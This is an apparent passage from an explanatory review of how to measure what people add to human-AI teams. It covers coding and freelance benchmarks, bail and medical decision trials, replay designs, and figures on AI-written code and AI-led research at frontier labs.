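| Medium | 13.3% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 26.0 points | 13.3 points |
| Hard | 6.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 23.3 points | 16.7 points |

Each human and team percentage comes from only 30 attempts, so the pattern is tentative. For hard tasks, it is based on two successes without the AI and seven with it.

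### Choosing tasks that the AI fails

The large human contribution is partly a result of the benchmark's design. The AI alone scored only 0.67%, so people could hardly lower the score. Even if every participant had failed every task, *T* − *A* would have been −0.67 points.

An invented set of 1,000 tasks shows how much the choice of tasks can matter:

| | Tasks | Solved by AI alone | Solved by team | Difference |
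|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that the AI can solve | 800 | 800 | 730 | −70 |
| Tasks that the AI can't solve | 200 | 0 | 60 | +60 |
| All tasks | 1,000 | 800 | 790 | −10 |

People lower the AI's score by 1 percentage point over all the tasks, but they would raise it by 30 points on a benchmark made up of only the 200 tasks that the AI can't solve.

*Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reported a much smaller gain than CentaurEval. It used 1,886 questions on general knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and the detection of deception, and GPT-5-mini did better on them than untrained people. The paper's basic method of combining human and AI judgments scored only 0.4 points above the AI alone. The two studies also used different people and methods, so the difference in tasks may not explain the whole gap.

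CentaurEval's figure is still useful to a firm that gives people only the tasks its AI can't do. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which played no part in choosing the templates, solved none of the 450 tasks at the first attempt, so the AI's failures were not just due to chance during selection. But to work out what people add to all of its programming, the firm would also need to know how common such tasks are and how often people spoil work that the AI would have got right.

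It is less clear what kind of human ability the benchmark measures. Luo and colleagues made the task descriptions wordy so that AI models would struggle to interpret them. One of the easy tasks, stated plainly, is to count how many numbers up to some limit are palindromes in binary. Part of the human contribution may have been making convoluted descriptions clear. Participants rated the tasks' realism at 4.07 out of 5 on average, but most had little professional experience. Giving the AI the plain descriptions as well would show how much of its difficulty came from the wording.

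The AI alone and the teams also worked on different versions of the tasks. Two experts checked the fixed set of 450 for consistent difficulty, and small differences could hardly produce a gap of 30 points. But because the versions differed, the results can't be compared case by case, so nobody can count how often people corrected or spoiled a particular solution.

The AI also used more computing in a team, about 2.2 million tokens per task compared with 0.5 million alone. When Luo and colleagues gave the AI ten attempts at each task on its own, which would take about 5 million tokens, it still solved only 3.11%. Extra computing spent on repeated attempts can't account for the teams' advantage, though a single longer attempt might give a different result.

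The most important limitation is that Luo and colleagues tested only models that Copilot offered on 26 July 2025, which did not include OpenAI's o3 or GPT-5. They acknowledge that whether a task needs a person depends on the model, and that better agents may solve some of these tasks alone. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so Claude Sonnet 4's solo score of 0.67% does not indicate what a 2026 model would score. Subtracting a newer model's solo score from the old team score of 31.11% would also be wrong, because people working with the newer model would probably do better too.

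### UpBench and the value of feedback

*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks that favour the AI. Its 322 jobs are simple, well-defined projects that clients had paid for on Upwork, the freelance marketplace where the researchers work. According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, Upwork left out complex work because the agents had no reasonable chance of completing it, and says such work is the vast majority of what the platform handles.

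Experienced freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job, such as a word count or the columns a spreadsheet must contain. An AI agent then attempted the job without web access. If it failed any criterion that the freelancers had marked as critical or important, a freelancer explained what was wrong and the agent tried again. The AI produced the work and people supplied corrections, so this is a human-in-the-loop system as Natarajan and colleagues define it.

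| Model | Passed at first attempt | Passed after one round of feedback | Gain | Retried jobs that then passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 11.5 points | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 12.4 points | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 14.0 points | 19.0% |

These gains combine the effects of the feedback and a second chance. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't let the agents retry the failed jobs without feedback. If Claude would have passed 10% of its retried jobs that way, the feedback would account for only about 6.6 points of Claude's 11.5-point gain. The agents also learned from the feedback which criteria they had failed, and they had to meet those same criteria to pass on the retry. A client's comments might help less if the client couldn't say exactly what was missing.

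The gain can't be negative, because only failed jobs got a second attempt. In ordinary work, a reviewer may ask for changes to something that was already good enough and make it worse. To detect such harm, Yi and colleagues would have had to send some successful jobs back with feedback too.

UpBench also had no human-alone score. Freelancers had completed the jobs for real clients, but nobody graded that work against the new criteria. UpBench therefore can't show whether the AI with feedback did better or worse than a freelancer would have done alone.

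Yi and colleagues do offer a way to weigh the gain against its cost. Human help is worth buying if the value of a successful job exceeds

(extra cost) / (increase in the chance of success).

If reviewing a job cost $10, Claude's gain of 11.5 points would justify the review for jobs worth more than about $87. If the feedback accounted for only 6.6 of those points and an unaided retry cost almost nothing, the threshold would rise to about $152. Cost matters because runs with human guidance took 14.5 minutes on average, compared with 3.6 minutes for the AI alone, according to People Managing People.

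### Following the human contribution from model to model

A benchmark could show how the human contribution changes if it tested the same people on the same tasks with each new model, and measured all three conditions every time. With invented scores, the results might look like this:

| Model | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Team minus human alone | Team minus AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
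| Oldest | 50% | 30% | 62% | +12 points | +32 points |
| Newer | 50% | 60% | 72% | +22 points | +12 points |
| Newest | 50% | 85% | 83% | +33 points | −2 points |

The last column shows that people had started to make the AI's results slightly worse. This can't be seen from the team's gain over the human alone, which kept growing.

Such a trend is visible only if the set includes tasks that the AI can already do. If researchers replaced every solved task with one that the latest model fails, the AI alone would always score near zero and people would always seem indispensable. *cyborg evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends tasks of varying difficulty, or tasks with an open-ended score, such as the money a model makes in a simulated business. Either kind leaves room for future models to score higher on the same tasks.

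Since doing a task once affects how a person does it again, researchers would have to randomly assign each person some tasks to do alone and others to do with the AI, making sure that each task is attempted both ways. The AI should also attempt every task alone, with the same computing budget. For later rounds, researchers would need a large stock of unpublished tasks of known difficulty, since participants may remember the old tasks and published ones may enter the training data of new models.

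People also change between rounds. They may learn to use AI better or lose practice at working without it. Repeating the human-alone condition would show whether their solo ability had changed. To detect a change in how well they work with AI, researchers could give them the previous model again for some tasks. If they did better with it than they had a year earlier, the improvement could not come from the model.

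The cost is manageable, at least for programming students. Luo and colleagues paid participants about $1,800 for 180 task attempts. The 90 team attempts left a margin of error of nine or ten points on the team's score. Reducing it to three points would take about 1,000 team attempts. At the same rate, that would be roughly $10,000 in payments for each new model, plus a similar amount for people working alone. Experienced professionals would charge much more, but a benchmark that used only students couldn't measure what professionals add.

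## Trials and records of real decisions

An organisation that already uses an AI program can rarely compare all three conditions. It has a record of what its staff decided with the program's help and what happened next. It can also run the program again on old cases, but it often can't tell whether the program's recommendation would have been right.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes a small-loans company that he advised as a graduate student. Loan officers had decided all the past applications, and the company wanted to know whether a program could make better decisions. If an officer had approved a loan that the program would have refused, the repayment record showed which was right. If an officer had refused a loan that the program would have approved, there was no repayment record. This is the problem of selective labels,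 where people see an outcome only if the decision allowed it to occur.

Selective labels hide one of the main things an expert can contribute. A loan officer helps the company by refusing a bad loan that the program would have approved, but because the loan was never made, no record can show that it would have gone unpaid. The company also can't assume that refused applicants would have repaid as often as similar applicants who got loans, because the officer may have noticed something that isn't in the file.

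### Accurate predictions and worse outcomes

Van Amsterdam and colleagues argue that accurate predictions don't show that a medical program helps patients, though developers often present them as evidence that it will. Their example is a model that uses the growth rate of tumours to predict how long people with advanced lung cancer will live. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so a physician who sees the prediction may decide that they won't live long enough to benefit from radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the physician would be withholding it from the patients it would have helped most.

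The model will still look accurate afterwards. Here are some invented figures for 200 patients:

| | Survive six months if everyone gets radiotherapy | Survive six months if the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 25 |
| All 200 patients | 100 | 85 |
| The model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better prognosis than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. It rises because the patients with the worse prognosis now do even worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves that this can happen without any extreme assumptions about the treatment. A model can also seem to get worse because it helped patients. If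 physicians use it to find people at high risk of a heart attack and treat them successfully, fewer of the people it flagged have heart attacks.

The same figures can make a physician's contribution look like a mistake. If she sees the model's predictions and still gives everyone radiotherapy, fifteen more patients survive than if the model had decided. But the model's AUC stays at 0.60, when it would have been 0.68 without her.

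Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster randomised trial the ultimate test. Researchers randomly assign groups of clinicians to work with or without the model, then compare their patients' outcomes. This measures what the model adds to the clinicians' work. To measure what the clinicians add, researchers would also need outcomes from the model deciding alone, which few hospitals would allow.

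Another of their suggestions can supply the missing AI-alone figure. An ordinary drug or radiotherapy trial assigns treatment at random, so some patients happen to get what the model would have chosen. Their average outcome estimates how the model would do by itself. In the example, these are the patients with slow-growing tumours who got radiotherapy, of whom 60% survived, and those with fast-growing tumours who did not, of whom 25% survived. Six-month survival under the model alone would therefore be 42.5%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that such an estimate ignores clinicians who don't follow the model. This makes it less suitable for predicting what will happen in a clinic, but an AI-alone figure has to leave out clinicians' departures from the model.

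### What randomised advice can show

Courts and banks can't hand out bail or loans at random. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore randomise only the advice, and leave every decision to a person. Their framework relies on potential outcomes, which are the things that would happen under each possible decision. For a bail hearing, the one that matters is whether the arrested person would offend if released on a signature. The judge can then make two kinds of error, releasing someone who goes on to offend (a bad release) or demanding cash bail from someone who would have behaved (unnecessary bail). If an unnecessary bail is ℓ times as bad as a bad release, then

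average loss = share of bad releases + ℓ × share of unnecessary bails.

Nobody can observe the share of unnecessary bails, because nobody knows how the people who had to post bail would have behaved otherwise. Yet researchers can still work out exactly how much the advice changed it. Suppose that the judge decides 1,000 hearings without the advice and 1,000 with it:

| | Advice hidden | Advice shown | Change |
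|---|---|---|---|
| Released and offended | 150 | 130 | −20 |
| Released and behaved | 600 | 590 | −10 |
| Cash bail, would have offended | unknown | unknown | +20 |
| Cash bail, would have behaved | unknown | unknown | +10 |

Because chance determined which hearings came with advice, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave if released. The judge released ten fewer of these people when the advice was visible, so ten more must have had to post bail. The average loss per 1,000 hearings therefore changes by −20 + 10ℓ. The advice helps if an unnecessary bail is less than twice as bad as a bad release, and hurts if it is worse than that.

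This argument needs two further conditions. The arrested person must not know whether the judge saw the advice, since knowing might affect their behaviour. The advice in one hearing must not affect the judge's decision in another, which would happen if the judge learned something from the tool and applied it when the tool was hidden. To make this second condition more plausible, Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests.

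Comparing the judge with the AI alone is harder, because there is no group of hearings in which the AI decided. Researchers do know what it recommended in each hearing:

| Judge's decision | AI's recommendation | Can researchers tell which was right? |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | No need, since both decisions are the same |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | No need, since both decisions are the same |
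| Release | Cash bail | Yes, from what the person did next |
| Cash bail | Release | No |

In the last row, the judge demanded bail from people whom the AI would release, so the records don't show what would have happened if the judge had released them. The judge may have been right in all of those hearings or in none, so researchers can only calculate a lowest and a highest possible difference between the judge and the AI. With one group of hearings, the distance between these two bounds is (1 + ℓ) times the share of hearings in the last row. The bounds are therefore close together when such hearings are rare.

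Having two groups narrows the bounds further. Both groups should contain the same share of people whom the AI would release and who would then offend. If researchers observe a larger share of them in one group, they can use that figure as a minimum for both. They can do the same for people who would not offend.

### The Dane County bail trial

The Wisconsin trial used the Public Safety Assessment, which takes a person's age and nine facts about their criminal history and scores three risks: missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge departed from the recommendation in 30.1% of hearings when it was hidden and in 24.5% when it was shown.

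| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 943 | 948 |
| Both chose release | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Judge released, tool recommended bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge set bail, tool recommended release | 89 | 70 |
| Share given cash bail by the judge | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions on any of the three outcomes. They hardly changed how many people had to post bail, so they mostly affected who had to. D'Amour rewrites the change in loss in a form that helps here:

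change in loss = (1 + ℓ) × change in bad releases − ℓ × change in the release rate.

The release rate was almost constant, so the tool could have helped only by reducing the number of released people who went on to offend, and the trial showed no clear reduction.

That comparison measures what the tool added to the judge's decisions. Comparing the judge using the tool with the tool alone estimates the marginal human contribution, *T* − *A*, which is how much worse the decisions would have been if the tool's recommendations had taken effect automatically.

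The 948 hearings with a visible recommendation show how the bounds work. In this example, only the number of arrests is invented. Suppose that 8 of the 162 people whom the judge released against the tool's advice were later arrested for a violent crime. The judge would then have been right about 154 and wrong about 8, a net gain of 146 correct decisions over the tool. The 70 people in the last kind of disagreement could change that gain by anything from −70 to +70. The judge would therefore have made between 76 and 216 more correct decisions than the tool, a contribution of 8 to 23 percentage points.

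In the actual analysis, the tool alone would have led to unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. It also made significantly more errors overall when the researchers counted only violent crime. The evidence on missed court dates is less clear. Ben-Michael and colleagues, in a 2024 draft, describe the tool as significantly worse on this measure too, but a later calculation in the same draft supports this only if an unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who misses court.

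For violent crime, the judge alone does better than the tool if ℓ is at least 0.35, meaning that three unnecessary bails are at least slightly worse than one release followed by a violent crime. Many people would weigh a violent crime more heavily than that, and for them the trial doesn't show which is better. The researchers tried values of ℓ from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the data favoured the tool.

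The judge may also have beaten the tool mostly by being more lenient, rather than by judging individuals well. The tool recommended bail in more than a third of hearings, and the judge demanded it in a quarter. Violent crime was rare, at about 5% of cases, so almost any release counted as correct on that measure. Releasing a random half of the people for whom the tool recommended bail would almost certainly have beaten the tool too. A positive *T* − *A* still means that the judge improved on the tool by the chosen standard, but a more lenient formula might have achieved the same improvement without a judge. To test whether the judge knew whom to release, researchers would have to compare the judge with a version of the tool that recommends bail as often as the judge demanded it.

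The standard is also open to question because it counts bail as correct for anyone who would have offended on a signature release, including people who would post bail and offend anyway. The tool's recommendation is based on all three risks, so scoring it on violent crime alone penalises it for recommending bail for someone likely to miss court. The results are interim and cover about 40% of the cases in the trial.

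The framework lets researchers reuse an old trial to test an AI that played no part in it. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the same facts about each arrested person to Llama 3, an openly available language model, and asked it to choose between release and bail. It was harsher than the judge and made more errors. This result is weak evidence about newer models, but anyone with the data could test those in the same way. Such a test compares the new AI's decisions with the decisions the judge made at the time. It can't measure *T* − *A* for the new AI, because nobody knows what the judge would have decided after seeing its advice.

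In the final version of their paper, published in 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues contrast this approach with ordinary A/B testing, in which a company shows two versions of a product to random groups of users and compares the results. An A/B test could show that the tool changed the judge's decisions or the number of later arrests, but not whether the judge had demanded bail from the right people.

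An experiment with judges in Pakistan measured how fast they worked. According to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, most of the gains from an assistant called JudgeGPT disappeared if the judges had no training in using it. Judges asked it to evaluate a decision or draft reasoning by itself in only about a fifth of their requests, and training made them more likely to decide for themselves and use it only for writing up. The judges therefore seem to have made most of the decisions themselves. The data on speed and requests don't show whether their decisions were better than JudgeGPT's would have been.

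### Replaying some of the work

Many tasks, unlike bail hearings, can be repeated. A software firm can ask an engineer to redo a task without AI, or let a coding agent attempt it alone, and then run the same tests on the result. Each replay takes staff time or computing. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) proposes a method, TEAM-DESIGN, for choosing which tasks to replay when a firm wants to know whether its human-AI team does better than both the human alone and the agent alone.

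The firm starts with a small pilot, in which it runs all three conditions on the same tasks. The pilot gives a rough idea of the team's lead over each member. It also provides data for a model that predicts the missing results from information such as the running time or the number of failed tests. For every other task, the firm uses the prediction and corrects it if there is a replay. If *q* is the probability of a replay, the estimated gain on a task is

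team's result − prediction − (replay result − prediction) / *q*,

without the last term if there is no replay.

Suppose the team solved a task (a result of 1), the model predicts a 60% chance that the agent would solve it alone, and the probability of a replay is 20%. Without a replay, the estimated gain is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If there is a replay and the agent fails, the estimate is 0.4 + 0.6 / 0.2 = 3.4. For a task that the agent can't solve alone, the average estimate is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 3.4 = 1, which is the true gain. Bad predictions make the final estimate less precise, but they don't bias it.

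The remaining problem is to choose *q* for each task. Khosravi and Huo prove that the best choice is a square-root rule,

*q* = √(λ*s* / (η*d*²*c*)),

kept between a minimum set in advance and 1. Here *s* is the expected squared error of the prediction, *c* is the cost of the replay and *d* is the team's lead over the member in question, minus any margin the firm requires. The weight λ shifts replays towards whichever comparison is harder to settle, and η is set so that the total cost fits the budget.

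For agent-only replays, suppose that λ / (η*d*²) equals 1, with costs in dollars. The rule then gives:

| Task | Squared error *s* | Cost *c* | Probability of a replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.04 | $1 | √0.04 = 20% |
| Unusual | 0.16 | $1 | √0.16 = 40% |
| Unusual and slow to run | 0.16 | $4 | √0.04 = 20% |

A task is twice as likely to be replayed if its result is four times as hard to predict, and half as likely if it costs four times as much. If the three kinds of task are equally common, the replays cost about 47 cents per task on average.

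Smaller differences in performance take more replays to measure reliably. Suppose the team outperforms the human alone by 10 percentage points and the agent alone by 5, and the two members' results are equally hard to predict. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of replays required, so the firm might replay 40% of tasks with the agent alone and 10% with the human alone.

In simulations where one comparison was much harder than the other, TEAM-DESIGN established in 77% of attempts that the team beat both members, compared with 65% for a standard method that ignores how close each comparison is. When the two comparisons were about equally hard, TEAM-DESIGN did worse than the standard method, succeeding in 39% of attempts compared with 44%.

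A firm that only wants to know the human contribution can leave out the human-only replays, because *T* − *A* doesn't depend on how the person performs alone. This makes the evaluation much cheaper, since running an agent again usually costs less than an engineer's time. The firm still has to decide what the agent receives in the replay. If an engineer rewrote a vague request before passing it to the agent, the replay should start from the vague request. Otherwise, *A* includes part of the engineer's contribution.

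Replays work for software because the firm can test whatever the agent produces. They don't solve the problem of selective labels. Rerunning a bail tool, for example, produces another recommendation, but the outcome of following it remains unknown.

### Clinicians with and without AI

Khosravi and Huo also reanalyse two studies in which clinicians judged the same medical images with and without AI. One used chest X-rays and the other used pictures of possible melanomas, a type of skin cancer. They are among the few clinical datasets that include all three conditions for each case. Clinicians and the AI gave probabilities, which were scored as 1 minus the Brier penalty described earlier, so higher scores are better.

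| Setting | Judgments | Team minus human alone | Team minus AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, design 2, no patient history | 1,980 | +0.006 | −0.018 |
| Chest X-ray, design 2, with history | 1,977 | +0.002 | −0.014 |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, no history | 875 | +0.019 | −0.025 |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, with history | 875 | +0.011 | −0.016 |
| Melanoma, AI advice | 1,508 | +0.084 | −0.021 |
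| Melanoma, AI advice with explanations | 1,508 | +0.071 | −0.033 |

Clinicians scored higher with AI than without it in all six settings, although two of the gains on chest X-rays could easily be due to chance. Clinicians using AI also scored lower than the AI alone in every setting, and five of the six shortfalls are more than twice their standard error. As with the hotel reviews, a comparison with unaided people alone would miss this shortfall.

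The losses were a little smaller when the radiologists had the patient's history, which fits the idea that people contribute more when they have more information, but the difference is too small to rule out chance. The scoring rule may also disadvantage clinicians, because it penalises anyone who ranks patients correctly but states probabilities that are too high or too low. Most importantly, these were reader studies, so nobody treated a patient based on the answers, and radiologists could not order a second scan in a doubtful case.

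Other recent studies of clinicians don't compare clinicians using AI with the AI alone, so they can't show what the clinicians contributed. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* reports a trial in which 31 pharmacists worked without AI and were also randomly assigned to receive either AI advice alone or advice that showed how uncertain the AI was. Fifteen pharmacists in each group finished, and the analysis covers 2,449 decisions without AI, 1,365 with plain advice and 1,391 with the uncertainty shown. Bad advice lowered accuracy when the uncertainty wasn't shown. Showing the uncertainty protected pharmacists against bad advice to approve a medication. The trial shows how the AI affected the pharmacists, but not whether they improved on the AI.

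*Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* describes an experiment in which clinicians chose radiation doses for cancer patients, first alone and then with AI advice. They changed 41 of 72 decisions for lung cancer and 34 of 72 for liver cancer. But most statistical tests found no significant shift in doses when the decisions were grouped by clinician or by patient, so averages can miss much of the AI's influence on individual decisions. Some of the doses might have changed on a second look even without AI, and the number of changes doesn't show whether the new doses would have been better for patients.

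### When the AI alone gets better

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates several AI agents to question a simulated patient, order tests and debate possible diagnoses. Microsoft announced the study in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference works. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 80% of common emergency cases.

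Physicians' scores depend on which physicians are tested and what resources they may use. 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the physicians tested were general practitioners and general internists, although specialists would normally handle such cases. In an earlier version of the study, 21 physicians scored 19.9%. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports that they weren't allowed to use search engines, textbooks or AI, or to ask colleagues.

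The reported results compare physicians alone with the AI alone and include no score for physicians working with MAI-DxO. They can't show whether a physician would raise or lower its 83%, but they do indicate how hard it would be to raise. Suppose a physician who is right 36% of the time works with an AI, and their errors are independent. She accepts 80% of the corrections she needs and keeps 70% of her right answers when the AI is wrong, like the physician in the first hospital from the scan example.

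| | AI alone is right 50% of the time | AI alone is right 83% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Only the human is right | 18.0% | 6.1% |
| Only the AI is right | 32.0% | 53.1% |
| Team | 56.2% | 76.7% |
| Team minus human alone | +20.2 points | +40.7 points |
| Team minus AI alone | +6.2 points | −6.3 points |

Her contribution turns negative although she uses the advice equally well, as happened when the program in the scan example improved. Even if she kept all her own right answers, she would have to accept at least 89% of the stronger AI's corrections to avoid lowering its score. The same report attributes much of MAI-DxO's improvement to the stronger models it runs on, so the share of corrections she must accept will probably keep rising.

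These calculations apply to the simulation, where requesting a test returns the result. In a hospital, somebody has to examine the patient, notice what the patient leaves out and decide whether a test is worth the risk. Diagnostic scores on simulated cases do not measure the physician's contribution to this work. Microsoft plans a hospital study. To measure what physicians add there, the researchers would need to record MAI-DxO's diagnosis before the physician responds to it, and which of the facts it used came from the physician.

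## What records, disclosures and questionnaires say about who contributed

Nobody can repeat a two-year research project, or a company's whole output, without the people who did the work. Evidence about who contributed to such work therefore comes mostly from counts of what people and AI each did, researchers' accounts of how they used AI, and questionnaires. This evidence includes no AI-alone condition, so it can't be used to calculate *T* − *A*, the marginal human contribution. But it covers work that short experiments leave out, such as choosing a problem, checking a result and keeping a long project on course.

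### Shares of code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure is the share of production lines attributed to Claude in Anthropic's records. The company considers it conservative because some of Claude's lines are missing from the records and some of the lines not attributed to Claude were generated automatically. Its leaders had put the share at 90% or more by including scripts and experimental code. In October, Infobae reported from a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Some of the increase since May may be due to a different way of counting.

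Decrypt reported in October 2026 that about 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of the lab's production code. Both can be true because a person can be involved in a change that AI writes. Suppose that AI writes every line of 90 changes out of 100, and that people steer or contribute to 88. At least 78 changes then count towards both totals, and a company could truthfully report either that AI wrote 90% of its changes or that people steered or contributed to 88% of them.

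Neither figure is a share of the result. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has guessed on its blog that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. For example, if an engineer still writes 100 lines a day and an AI adds 900, the AI writes 90% of the code. If each of its lines is worth a ninth as much as one of hers, her output has doubled, and half of its value still comes from the lines she wrote.

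Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company also says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI had roughly quadrupled people's output, and Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. A falling human share doesn't necessarily mean that people write less code. One fifth of eight times as much code is 1.6 times an engineer's whole output in 2024, though not all of that fifth is handwritten.

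AI also changes which work gets done. For this reason, a reader commenting on the Redwood Research blog called the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years, and Anthropic presents it as work that nobody would otherwise have done. Such work increases Claude's share of the work without replacing anything that people were doing.

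Expertise can make a person's share of the work look smaller. In the 400,000 coding sessions described at the start, Anthropic found that Claude did more work per instruction when the user knew more about the subject. An expert who gives one good instruction may therefore seem to have contributed less than a novice who gives ten poor ones.

### Shares of leadership

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research and development is done by AI. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of this work at Anthropic in August 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the company arrived at the figure. Anthropic gathered about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail,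 with 378 at the finest. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was.

The ratings use a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, where the AI works entirely by itself. At AL4, the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. None of the work reached AL5. Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and led or collaborated on more than 90%.

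This measure is more informative than a count of lines because it covers research as well as code and considers how people and AI divided each task. But Claude assessed its own role, and it may lack information about decisions people made in conversation with each other. Comparing its ratings with employees' ratings of a sample of the same tasks would show how much the results depend on the rater. The rise from February may also be less abrupt than it looks, since a small improvement can move many tasks from "AI collaborates" to "AI leads" at once.

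Even a perfect rating wouldn't show whether a supervisor caught a mistake that would have ruined a month of training or approved everything without reading it.

Outsiders have had only limited success in checking the evidence behind such figures. METR, an independent evaluator with access to internal data, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate doesn't measure how much of the work people did. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

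In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up from AI, according to Decrypt. But in November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The 88% figure can't be used to tell which description is more accurate, because a person may steer a change that would have taken ten times as long without AI.

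### Checking and choosing

Time records have the same weakness as counts of code, but they can show where human attention is scarce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. By that count, people did a seventh of the work. However, even non-technical employees would have needed half of their working week to read everything their agents produced. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention limits what the agents can achieve. If so, an extra hour of a person's attention may add more than an extra hour of an agent's time, even when people work a small share of the hours.

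Records can also show how much checking people do. At Anthropic, according to IT之家, an automatic system flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000. Those 50 could include nearly all of the serious problems or hardly any. To find out, the company would have to also give people a random sample of the other transcripts, and record what they changed and whether the change was right.

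The choice of a problem is harder to count. Anthropic describes a project in which AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score ran from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing, though their result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents designed every experiment, so counting experiments would give them all the credit, even though people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

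The agents would have had nothing to work on without those choices, but this doesn't prove that the choices were difficult or that an AI couldn't have made them. Anthropic has tested smaller choices, starting with 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude took a wrong turn. Its best model in April 2026 was given only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another model, which was also given the outcome of the session, rated the proposal above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' proposals higher only about 20% of the time.

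Anthropic picked moments where the researcher had done badly, so the 64% is not the model's success rate against researchers in general. If one moment in ten were of that kind and the rest were like the second set, the model's proposal would be better about 24% of the time. Such moments would have to make up more than two thirds of the total for the model's proposal to be better more than half the time. Logs of real projects are valuable because they record choices that no laboratory task includes, but evaluators need to sample those choices at random.

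### Describing roles instead of dividing credit

Researchers who use AI increasingly disclose what it did. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, examine such disclosures in information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression. They argue against stating what percentage of a result came from the AI, because the percentage would depend on whether it was based on time spent, amount of text, number of proof steps, originality or importance. Some of these measures are also matters of opinion.

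Contributions also depend on one another. In one of their cases, Durcik, Fraccaroli and Roos reduced a conjecture about noisy signals to an inequality in three numbers, and GPT models contributed substantially to its proof in long discussions with the three mathematicians. Suppose, to simplify, that the people supplied only the reduction and the AI only the proof. The theorem needs both, so each has a marginal contribution of 100%. The Shapley value would give each of them half, even if the reduction took a year and the proof took a minute.

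Tian and Narayanan would instead have authors describe the roles of people and AI at each stage of the work. They classify these roles on five scales:

| Stage | Levels |
|---|---|
| Formulating the problem (F) | 0: people formulate it; 1: AI materially refines it; 2: AI originates it |
| Finding the solution (S) | 0: direct prompting; 1: sustained exchange between people and AI; 2: automated search or a system of agents |
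| Checking the reasoning (A) | 0: no complete check; 1: authors or collaborators; 2: an independent expert; 3: a proof assistant, a program that checks every step |
| Certifying computations (N) | 0: none needed; 1: ordinary numerical evidence; 2: a rigorous certificate; 3: a certificate that someone reproduced independently or verified formally |
| Explaining the result (T) | 0: AI leads the writing; 1: authors revise an AI draft; 2: people lead the writing |

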